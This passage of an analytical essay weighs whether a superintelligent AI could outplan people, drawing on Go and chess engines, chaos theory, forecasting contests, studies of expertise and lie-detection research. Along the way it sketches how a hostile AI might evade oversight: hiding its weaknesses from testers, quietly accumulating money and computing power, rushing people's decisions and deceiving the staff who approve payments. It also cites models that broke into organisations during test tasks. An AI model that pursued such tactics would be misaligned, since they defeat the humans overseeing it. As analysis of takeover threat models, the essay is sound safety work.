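KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, and it became good at resisting the original attack. But the researchers found variations that still worked. *Beyond the Board*, their summary of the later work, reports that a new attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and in 27% when it examined 65,536. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that another attacker won 56% of games against a stronger version from May 2024 that also examined 65,536 positions per move.

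Tseng and colleagues (2025), in the published version of *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- training on positions that people had built to show the weakness;
- repeated rounds in which an attacker looked for new weaknesses and the defender trained against them;
- replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a different one.

Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker that could adapt to them. This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem again, except that here the gaps keep reappearing in the stronger player's defences. However, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy, and finding new attacks on the defended programs took more computing power.

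So a large lead in ordinary games doesn't guarantee a win against an opponent who has studied the leader's mistakes. But the attackers had a great advantage, because they could play KataGo as often as they liked and it didn't change while they practised. Leela's developers similarly trained it against imitations of human players until it was good at exploiting people's mistakes. In both cases, the side that could study its opponent did far better than the ratings predicted.

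Stockfish's blind spots are less useful to its opponents than the weakness the Go researchers found, which they could bring about regularly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way through Black's defences. A beginner can see that it's a draw, because Black can move the king back and forth. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without progress. A commenter explains that such positions are rare, and that the developers accept changes only if they improve results in test games. Fixing the problem hasn't been worth the added complexity.

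### From the board to the world

Yudkowsky commented on the forum essay that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in domains that are more complicated and less well understood. He placed chess most of the way towards the simple, well-understood extreme, which he illustrated with noughts and crosses. For the other extreme, he imagined 21st-century Russia easily conquering 11th-century Earth with tanks. Another reader replied that extra intelligence might stop helping sooner in a complicated world. The reader added that the tanks come from a modern economy, and that 200 people with only modern knowledge might not conquer the 11th century.

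The reply is right about the example, which gives the Russians far more resources as well as more knowledge. Odds games are useful because they separate the two. But they also give Yudkowsky's general point some support, since Leela does best when the board is full and complicated, and loses much of its advantage when few pieces remain. The support is limited because even in a complicated chess position, the effect of each move on the board is certain. Outside chess, some things are too complicated for anyone to predict. Even a much better forecaster than today's would struggle to say whether it will rain on a given day next year.

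Practice is the most important difference. Leela needed hundreds of thousands of games to learn how to play people from a lost position, and even Stockfish, without that training, lost to a weak amateur. An AI fighting people for the first time could be more like Stockfish than Leela. It could learn from an enormous record of human behaviour, but that record doesn't include people resisting a superintelligence. People would have no practice either. They could test copies of the AI beforehand, as the Go researchers did with KataGo, but unlike KataGo, the AI might hide its weaknesses.

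In chess, both players also know from the first move that they are opponents. A bookkeeper who moves half the money abroad before his employer suspects him has removed her advantage before the contest begins. But people might also be able to remove an AI's advantage suddenly. Leela can lose only one piece at a time, while an AI might lose most of its computing power at once. Nobody knows whether such an AI's handicap would be like missing a knight or missing nearly every piece.

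People could have allies, even without help from other AI systems. The forum essay's author would bet heavily that all the world's grandmasters together couldn't win one game before AlphaZero won 100. If so, extra advisers add little skill in chess. Outside chess, allies can also bring resources, which is like adding pieces to the board. But they may disagree about how to use those resources, and some might join the other side.

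It also matters how often people have to win. A player who wins nine games in ten easily wins the match, but if a single loss were permanent, people with a 90% chance of winning each of ten separate conflicts would get through all ten only about 35% of the time. The AI might have just as little margin for error, since a failed attempt could lead people to shut it down and watch its successors more closely.

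Finally, people may have some control over how much time they get to decide. When Leela plays without a rook, switching from blitz to slow chess helps its human opponent by about 600 rating points, more than the roughly 400 that separate a strong club player from a grandmaster. A bank that holds every large payment for a day similarly gives its staff more time to think. An AI that could set the pace would have good reason to rush people.

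## What limits bind any planner?

Even a superintelligence sometimes gains nothing by thinking harder, because the answer it needs depends on details too small to measure or on facts that nobody has collected yet. How much these limits protect people depends on how close people already are to them, and on whether a planner can get what it wants without long forecasts or new facts.

### Twelve bounces

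Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, worked out how far ahead anyone could predict the path of a pinball bouncing between round discs. A small error about where the ball is becomes an error about the angle at which it leaves the next disc, so the uncertainty grows about fivefold with every collision:

uncertainty after n collisions = initial uncertainty × 5ⁿ

A pinball's path can't be predicted for more than 12 bounces, because nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the size of an atom, roughly a ten-billionth of a metre. Twelve collisions multiply an uncertainty of that size by about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is about the width of the discs the ball bounces off, so a forecaster can't tell which one it will hit next.

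Physicists call a system chaotic when small uncertainties grow exponentially like this. Better measurement extends predictions only a little. Someone who can locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, but would have to measure a million times more precisely to predict 12. Weather forecasters have a similar problem. Their simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a forecast based on the local historical average.

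Chaos weakens the claim that a more capable agent will tend to get what it wants, but only where its plan depends on a long chain of exact predictions.

### Steering instead of forecasting

One reader replied to Heninger that a good pinball player tries to keep the ball where she can hit it again. She doesn't try to predict 12 bounces. If she could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and correct its path after every bounce, her uncertainty would never grow beyond half a millimetre, however long she played. She would do far better than someone who measured the position to the nearest atom but then couldn't correct the ball's path.

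Chaos can even help an agent that keeps intervening, because a tiny push now can have a large effect later. But the agent has to know which push to give, and other people's pushes also affect the outcome. Another reader pointed out that opponents who react quickly can cancel such pushes even if they are much less clever than the agent, and that a chaotic system soon stops doing what the agent wants if the agent loses contact with it. Heninger suggests that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, though a persuader can adjust to each reply.

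An agent can also choose a plan that works whatever happens. A bookkeeper who takes two pence from every pound doesn't need to forecast the shop's sales. An AI could similarly collect money and computing power, which would be useful in almost any future.

Chaos therefore rules out some plans much more firmly than others. An agent couldn't rely on a remark today causing a particular minister to resign in three years, but it could pursue a rough aim and correct its course along the way. Each correction is another step that somebody might notice, so chaos also gives people a little more reason to doubt that a long plan would stay hidden. The bookkeeper's skimming needs no corrections, but it leaves a shortfall that his employer can find by counting.

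### Facts that have to be measured

If the existing evidence doesn't settle whether a new drug damages the liver after two years, an agent can't work out the answer by thought alone, because somebody has to take the drug and two years have to pass.

Even a perfect reasoner needs a certain amount of data. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 60% of the time. A reasoner who makes the best use of every toss, and stops as soon as it is 95% sure which coin it has, will need more than 130 tosses on average. A less able reasoner might need more, but even a superintelligence couldn't reach 95% certainty in ten tosses. To find out that quickly, it would need a better experiment, such as weighing the coin.

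An agent can save time by running many trials at once, but it then needs more equipment, money and people, all of which leave records. The need for experiments therefore weakens the claims that the agent will get what it wants, at least quickly, and that people won't notice it trying. It also gives people more time to stop a plan they have noticed.

An agent could get round this limit in several ways. Some new facts may be hidden in existing data, and experiments on software are fast and need no laboratory. A simulation can replace some physical experiments, although it can give wrong answers if its makers left out a fact they didn't know. An agent could also get other people to do its experiments openly. If a drug company asks an AI which compounds to test, the tests will leave many records, but nobody will find them suspicious.

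Clinical trials can combine several kinds of delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) mention the view that AI may speed up drug discovery while trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks, and ask whether simulations and better regulation could make testing faster. A hostile agent could ignore regulations and patient safety, but it would still have to wait for patients' bodies to respond.

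### How far above people are the limits?

A limit on every planner protects people only if people are already fairly close to it. If the best possible forecaster could see only slightly further than a good human one, a superintelligence would gain little from being cleverer. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits, but argues that this gives us no reason to think people have nearly reached them.

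Sotala starts with research on human experts, who seem to rely on pattern recognition and mental simulation. A firefighter uses the first to see at once that a fire is a typical garage fire, and the second to imagine where a rescue harness would pull on someone's body. People develop both through practice, but only if they find out how well they did.

This explains why experience helps much more in some jobs than in others. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, livestock judges, chess masters and accountants perform well, while parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers perform badly. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never learn the answer.

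The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events over many years, and found that the long-term ones were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who study judgement, concluded that predicting such events over the long term was impossible. They asked readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody could say how.

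Tetlock then ran a forecasting contest in which some people did much better than others, and he called the best of them superforecasters. Sotala reports their results as Brier scores, which measure the squared error of a forecast, so lower is better. On the scale he uses, 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5. In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25, which is what a forecaster would get by always giving the correct answer a probability of about 65%. The other forecasters scored 0.37, equivalent to about 57%. After the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07, equivalent to about 81%. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

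These results support Sotala's main point. Most people were well below the limit on these questions, and superforecasters did better without secret information or special knowledge of the subjects. But the questions were mostly about the next few months, such as whether North Korea would launch a certain type of missile by May, so the contest doesn't contradict Kahneman and Klein about forecasts over decades.

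Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on human thinking, and might master fields that are currently too hard for people. He also says we can't rule out AI becoming a dominant actor within days or weeks. His evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. If expertise depends on feedback, an AI could only become good at long political plans by learning from past ones or waiting to see how its own turned out.

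By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that much of the error in forecasting comes from randomness in the world, and that trained people are already close to the lowest error anyone could achieve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people worked in teams with simple tools.

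### Forecasting contests in 2026

AI forecasters have improved very quickly since then. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI systems would draw level in November 2026, give or take about a year. In July, ahead of that date, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI had ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions, but the margin was too small to show that it was better.

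Even the best forecasters, human or AI, are closer to guessing than to perfection. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores on an index where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning a little over 61.

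Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems made theirs later, on different questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty, but admits the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their track records, with a team of the ten best bots. The score for a yes-or-no question is:

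100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome ÷ professionals' probability for it)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. According to Metaculus, the bots averaged −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, but only −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the latest season. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they gave it about 0.25% less, a difference that luck could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

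In late 2026, the best AI forecasters are about as good as the best people. We would expect this if both were close to a limit on forecasting accuracy, but also if AI systems were passing the human level on their way up. The next year or two of results should help show which is happening, since AI forecasters would pull ahead only in the second case.

Some evidence suggests a ceiling on forecasting accuracy. Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench questions that came with a market price, which forecasters could have copied. By August, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it by more than luck could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. But the price already combines what many traders know, so it may be hard to beat even where much better forecasts are possible.

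Forecasts of company earnings provide evidence against a ceiling. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared forecasts by the start-up Samaya with analysts' estimates, and the AI won 40 of 50 comparisons. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, the AI would win at least 40 about once in 84,000 tries. However, companies' results often rise and fall together, so the comparisons weren't fully independent. The count also doesn't measure how much the AI won by.

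Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he explains why he changed his mind. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He doesn't think AI forecasters are close to their ceiling, partly because some of their faults, such as being unable to read certain web pages, look easy to fix.

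This speed matters even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about accuracy. An agent searching for a causal path that works has to compare a huge number of plans, and it could forecast the results of thousands in the time a human team takes to forecast one. Many decent forecasts are sometimes more useful to a planner than a single slightly better one.

But a planner needs a different kind of forecast from those in the contests. It has to know what will happen *if* it does something. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not reveal what causes what. Suppose shops hire guards because they have many thefts. Someone could correctly forecast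 that a shop with guards will have more thefts than one without, and still not know whether hiring a guard would help.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. An agent working against people would be unable to rerun real events this way.

Forecasting results therefore don't yet support the idea that AI could foresee the effects of its own plans much better than people. If forecasting accuracy has a ceiling close to the human level, that weakens the claim that the agent will get what it wants, at least where its plan depends on judging future events, but it does little to weaken the claim that people can't predict the agent. Human and AI forecasters have both often done badly at predicting AI itself. According to Alexander, top forecasters of both kinds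 gave AI only a 5% chance earlier in 2026 of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year, and it solved one within months.

### Slow institutions

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues described AI as a transformative technology whose abilities they expect to keep improving quickly. But they think how quickly it changes society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable it becomes. They criticise the view that superintelligence will easily overcome such obstacles. They attribute this view to many AI executives and, surprisingly, to some of the industry's strongest critics.

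They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked results and what it can do on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

Their position is mainly about how AI will spread through the economy, and many of the obstacles would delay honest users more than dishonest ones. A bank may spend two years deciding whether to let an AI approve payments, but someone who breaks into the bank's computers doesn't wait for that decision. Slow adoption still matters because it leaves people in control of more of what an AI might need. If a person has to approve every large payment, a hostile AI has to deceive or replace that person.

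Slow institutions thus weaken the claim that people couldn't stop the agent and, to a lesser extent, the claim that it would get what it wants. But this protection lasts only while they stay slow, and companies have a reason to hand more decisions to AI if their rivals have done so. Slow institutions may also react slowly when something goes wrong.

### People with AI on their side

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that an AI should be compared with people using every tool they have, including other AI systems. The comparison so far has mostly been with people working without AI. Writing when GPT-3 was a prominent language model, they divide AI systems by how long-term their goals are. A short-term system produces something people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, while a long-term system pursues a strategy that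 nobody can judge with confidence until it has played out. They think the contest that matters is between a long-term AI and people assisted by short-term AI.

Barak and Edelman compare two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. Both have excellent engineering, so the all-AI firm would need a chief executive who is much better at long-term strategy to outcompete the other. They doubt an AI would be, because chaos and the number of people involved make the distant future hard to predict however clever the planner is. A strategy with many branching moves and countermoves may be very strong in chess but much less useful when nobody can predict the replies.

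They also cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. Those who became chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and those who became doctors about 1.2 above, yet the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that leadership depends less on the abilities such tests measure.

The Swedish figures are weak evidence about superintelligence because they compare people who are fairly close in ability, and pay doesn't measure how well someone plans. The argument about the two firms is stronger. It rests only on the claim that being better at strategy adds little compared with what both sides can get from short-term AI, so it holds even if people are bad at strategy.

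Help from AI could weaken several claims at once. An AI could examine far more of an agent's actions than people could read, which would make a hidden plan easier to notice. AI could also make a plan easier to stop. Barak and Edelman suggest that people could use it to build many more computer systems with mathematically proven security. A good enough AI might even predict some of the agent's moves.

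The main reply is that this protects people only if the help is comparably capable and they can trust it. In chess, a person relaying moves from an engine rated 400 points below the opposing engine should score about nine points in a hundred games. A less capable assistant can be enough where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with the mathematical counterexample, but an opponent trying to fool the assistant could look for what it misses.

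Trust may be the harder condition to meet. If the shopkeeper hires a second bookkeeper to check the first and the two are friends, she gains nothing, and may be worse off because she worries less. Barak and Edelman say that systems with only short-term goals can't by design want to take over the world. Even if that is right, short-term goals aren't enough to make an AI trustworthy. The Claude models that broke into real organisations in 2026 were only trying to complete narrow test tasks.

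People could improve their chances by using assistants from different developers, limiting each one's power and checking their work against one another's. They would also have some time to prepare, because weaker AI systems come before stronger ones. The assistants might not be capable enough to help if the most capable system pulled ahead suddenly. A system six months behind might be a useful ally if progress were slow, but nearly useless if progress were very fast.

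## Why do people misjudge minds far above their own?

How long weaker AI systems would remain useful allies depends partly on how quickly AI advances from the level of an ordinary person to that of the smartest people. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both argue that this gap in ability is much smaller than it looks to us.

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky describes a line he draws in lectures, with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He thinks people picture intelligence this way because they only deal socially with other people. He then draws a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and much more room to the right. He reasons that Einstein and the village idiot have almost the same brain, while a chimpanzee's differs much more. Bostrom uses a similar drawing in *Superintelligence*. When the cognitive scientist Douglas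 Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's version in 2006, he said that Einstein should be far to the right.

People almost certainly judge intelligence mostly by comparing one person with another. But this doesn't show that the human range is narrow, or that intelligence far above it is possible. Those are claims about intelligence itself, and either could be true without the other.

### How long AI took to pass people

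If the range of human ability were narrow, a steadily improving program should go from beginner to champion quickly. AI Impacts looked up how long this took in several tasks.

| Task | Start and end | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to better than any human | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner to better than any human | over 30 years |
| Draughts | beginner to better than any human | over 30 years |
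| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) measures the period from 1957, when a program played about as well as a human beginner, to 2006, when the best program's rating passed the highest human one. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses 2017 as its end date, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. The draughts and StarCraft figures come from AI Impacts' summaries.

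Photographs are the exception, but the three-year figure is based on very few people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses the median of five people who tried the task as the untrained level, and the better of two annotators as the trained level. Someone with years of practice might have made fewer mistakes, and AI would then have taken longer to catch up. The chess figure is also uncertain, because AI Impacts couldn't trace the source of the 1950s ratings.

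If programs took a long time to get from beginner to champion level, that might only mean that progress was slow at every level, so it helps to compare that time with how long they took to reach beginner level. Chess fits Hofstadter's picture, since programs seem to have played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play a whole game, and then took half a century to pass the champions. Image recognition fits Yudkowsky's, since programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one.

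According to AI Impacts, the best chess program gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020. By 2020 it was nearly 700 points above the highest rating any human has reached. Chess programs took a long time to cross the human range, then kept improving without slowing down. If other abilities followed this pattern, people would get decades of warning, but progress wouldn't pause at human level while they prepared.

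Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, suggests that people may differ in intelligence because some carry more harmful mutations than others. If so, we can't learn much from the similarity between two brains about how hard it is to build something as clever as the better one. Grace compares the brains to rocket cars built to one design, some of which barely move because a part is broken. Mending a fuel tank takes an afternoon, but inventing a rocket car took centuries, so an inventor whose home-made car matches the slowest of them is still nowhere near matching the fastest. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds that, for the same reason, we can't infer much about the pace of AI from how much people vary.

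The writer Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he suggests that a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its average performance stays within the human range for years. His example was the self-driving cars of the time, which had excellent reflexes but handled ice badly. He doubted that this explained everything, because it would be odd for the average to land in the human range so often. Where it does apply, though, a system that looks mediocre on average could already be superhuman at the one part of a plan that matters.

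### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

In 2026, AI crossed the human range on one test within months. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March, is a set of small video games without instructions. Players have to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of the games. The leading AI models scored under 1% at launch, and *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that the next two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

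By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserves their hidden reasoning between moves. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% on the adapted setup, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the same model on the standard setup. Cheaper systems soon followed, including one described by Frieder (2026) in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, which ran an open model offline on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard.

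A score near zero can hide how close a player is to succeeding, so people could easily have misread AI's score of 0.43% in spring as a sign that it was hopeless at such games. Suppose a game requires 20 correct decisions in a row. A player who gets each one right 70% of the time will finish fewer than one game in 1,000. At 95% she will finish about 36%, and at 99% about 82%. A moderate improvement in each decision can therefore produce a much larger improvement in the score.

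ARC Prize noticed a similar all-or-nothing pattern. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI to still need more moves than people even in games it could solve.

Part of the jump came from the setup. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer, scored only 7.8% on the standard setup, which, according to The Decoder, discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the low scores puzzled the company because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI had expected its model to score higher than it did, whereas ARC Prize had underestimated what AI would go on to achieve. This is good evidence that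 even specialists are bad at predicting which tasks will be hard for AI, but weaker evidence that they always underestimate it.

The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world and that solving them doesn't prove human-level general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the result impressive but suspects that the model will have many problems with open-ended tasks. He seems to be right so far, since GPT-6.2 Astra fell well short of an employee's standard on Epoch's office work in the same month that it finished the games.

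### Recognising better work

People who underestimate a more capable mind might correct themselves once they see what it can do. Kruger and Dunning tested something close to this in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They gave 84 Cornell University students a grammar test and asked them to guess how they ranked. The weakest quarter scored at the 10th percentile on average, below about nine in ten students, but guessed that they had scored at the 61st.

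Some weeks later, Kruger and Dunning invited the weakest and strongest quarters back. Each student marked five other students' tests, chosen to reflect the full spread of results, and then looked at their own test again. The strong students' marks matched the true scores fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. The weak students' marks had a correlation of 0.37. After seeing the other tests, the strong students raised their estimates of their own rank, while the weak students didn't lower theirs and, if anything, raised them slightly.

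The wider finding, that the least able overestimate themselves most, is known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, and much of it may be a statistical artefact. On average, the 84 students guessed that they had scored at the 68th percentile. If every student had guessed 68 with no idea how they had done, the weakest quarter would have overestimated their results by 58 points and the strongest quarter would have underestimated theirs by 21. The actual errors were 51 and 19. A very similar pattern would therefore appear even if weak students were no worse than strong ones at judging their own performance, provided that everyone guessed badly and most people thought they were above average.

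McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, argue that statistics of this kind explain nearly all of the pattern. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, replies that the pattern is smaller but still present when researchers sort students by earlier grades instead of by the test they are guessing about. A large online study from 2021, which both sides cite, found that the data are better fitted by a model in which weak performers are worse at judging their own answers, but McIntosh and Della Sala point out that the improvement is too small to see on a graph. The critics seem to be right that the effect is small, though it may not be zero.

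This criticism applies less to the marking experiment, because it compares the marks students gave other people with those people's true scores. But it involved only 36 students, and the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant. The result is also unsurprising, since people who don't know a rule of grammar can't tell whether someone else has followed it. The students had no answer sheet, so marking the answers took the same knowledge as writing them. This matters for judging a superior mind, though, because people shown a superintelligence's plan might be in the same position if it relied on facts they didn't know.

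People judge better when they can see results. Chess players can tell that Stockfish is stronger without understanding its moves, because they lose to it. Dunning describes 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 of whom failed a test of the skill. Only three of the 36 realised at first that they had failed. After watching a video of themselves, 17 realised it, which still left more than half unaware.

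### "I can't see how"

*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* collects human feats that outsiders might call impossible. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, has identified Indonesia from a picture of plain blue sky and Jordan from its pavement. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York in detail after 20 minutes in a helicopter. The essay argues that if human abilities already look like magic, we should expect a superintelligence's to look even stranger.

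Several commenters were unimpressed. One said the video of Rainbolt's best guesses was heavily selected. A player who gets one sky photograph in 50 right will have about 100 successes to choose from after 5,000 rounds. The commenter added that Rainbolt credits deliberate practice for his skill, and that dozens of people play the game better. Another said that strong chess players who try playing blindfold are sometimes surprised by how easy it is. These feats come from long training in a narrow skill, so they don't show that a generally clever agent could do the same immediately.

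Identifying a country from a photograph, like the feats in Yudkowsky's quiz, is a reminder that an outsider's "I can't see how" is weak evidence that something can't be done. An outsider may see nothing useful in the pavement, but countries build their roads differently, so the photograph contains a clue whether or not she knows about it. If two countries' skies produced exactly the same photograph, however, no amount of practice or intelligence could tell them apart. So when people call a feat impossible, it matters whether they have a reason to think the necessary information is missing or have only failed to think of a method.

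### Giving intelligence too much credit

People also make the opposite mistake of treating a very intelligent agent as if it could do anything. To mark the far right of his scale, Yudkowsky mentions Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's comic novels, which starts from "I think therefore I am" and deduces the existence of rice pudding and income tax before anyone can switch it off. Rice pudding could not really be deduced this way, because "I think therefore I am" is just as true in a world without it. Yudkowsky admits that arguing from fiction is a fallacy, and he warns that when we imagine what a superintelligence would say, the words come only from our own minds. In *Einstein's Superpowers*, he also criticises talking about Einstein and Newton as if they had something magical.

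People can easily credit intelligence with results that came from something else. The essay on magic uses the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who kept his business going from prison, as a warning to anyone who hopes to confine an AI. Commenters replied that his brother ran the business and that associates brought him suitcases of cash for bribes. An AI without money or loyal helpers would first have to acquire some equivalent.

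In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that nothing explicable is beyond human understanding in principle. Part of his argument is that any general-purpose computer can run every program that another can, given enough time and memory. On this view, a machine might think faster than people and hold more in mind, but people could make up the difference with tools. If Deutsch is right, Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish is badly wrong, because people could eventually follow any explanation a superintelligence gave them.

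The argument from computing has a gap, because a person can carry out every step of a process without understanding it. Someone who worked through a chess program on paper would get the right move but might have no idea why it was good. Deutsch therefore also needs the claim that people can turn any such process into an explanation they can grasp. Grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, which is encouraging evidence for this claim, but in most cases they still missed more than half of its moves.

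Even if Deutsch is right in principle, people still have to understand a plan before it succeeds. In the Go researchers' experiments, KataGo examined up to ten million positions before a move. A person examining one every second without sleeping would need nearly four months. Computers can help, but people also need time to study what the computers find, and a superintelligence needn't explain anything to them. The shopkeeper could learn enough accountancy to follow everything her bookkeeper does, but if that takes her three years and he needs only two to steal from her, she won't understand the theft until a year after he has gone.

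## Are people who think they cannot be fooled harder to fool?

Some people are sure they would recognise manipulation by a superintelligence. A common retort is that such people are the easiest to fool. Their confidence is like that of a shopkeeper who can't follow her bookkeeper's accounts but still trusts herself to tell when he is lying to her face. She may feel this way because she has dealt with salesmen for thirty years and can't remember one who fooled her.

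The retort mixes up three claims: that clever people are easier to fool than others, that confidence is a poor guide to how well someone resists being fooled, and that confidence itself does harm by making people drop their guard. The evidence for the second claim is much better than for the other two.

### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether somebody was lying. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 54% of the time. They accepted 61% of true statements but spotted only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

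Suppose one in ten of the bookkeeper's statements is a lie. If the shopkeeper judges as well as the people in these experiments, feeling that a statement is a lie should raise the probability that it is one only from 10% to about 12%, and feeling that it is honest should lower that probability to about 9%.

The judges in these experiments had a hard task because they didn't know the speakers, had no training or equipment, and had to decide on the spot after a brief encounter. Many of the lies were also minor, so the liars had little reason to be nervous. Bond and DePaulo think most people expect a liar to be anxious and ashamed, and therefore suspect honest people who look worried and believe liars who don't. They found that speakers looked more deceptive when they badly wanted to be believed.

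People might be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs to look for. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations by pooling studies of what people look for and what liars do. People strongly associated lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59), but the main problem was that liars' behaviour gives little away. If so, someone who has spent decades learning to read faces has mostly been studying something that carries little information about lying.

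Outside the laboratory, people seldom rely on faces to detect lies. In *How People Really Detect Lies*, Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked students about a lie they had discovered. Most had learned of it from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often long afterwards, and hardly any from the liar's behaviour at the time. The shopkeeper's till receipts are therefore probably more useful for catching a lie than her thirty years of experience with salesmen.

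### What confidence is worth

Across 108 studies with 16,537 people, accuracy at spotting lies was not significantly related to confidence, age, sex, education or experience. Police officers, judges and psychologists did no better than students. In 1997, DePaulo and colleagues estimated that the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. With a correlation that small, someone in the more confident half of a group has about a 51% chance of being in the more accurate half.

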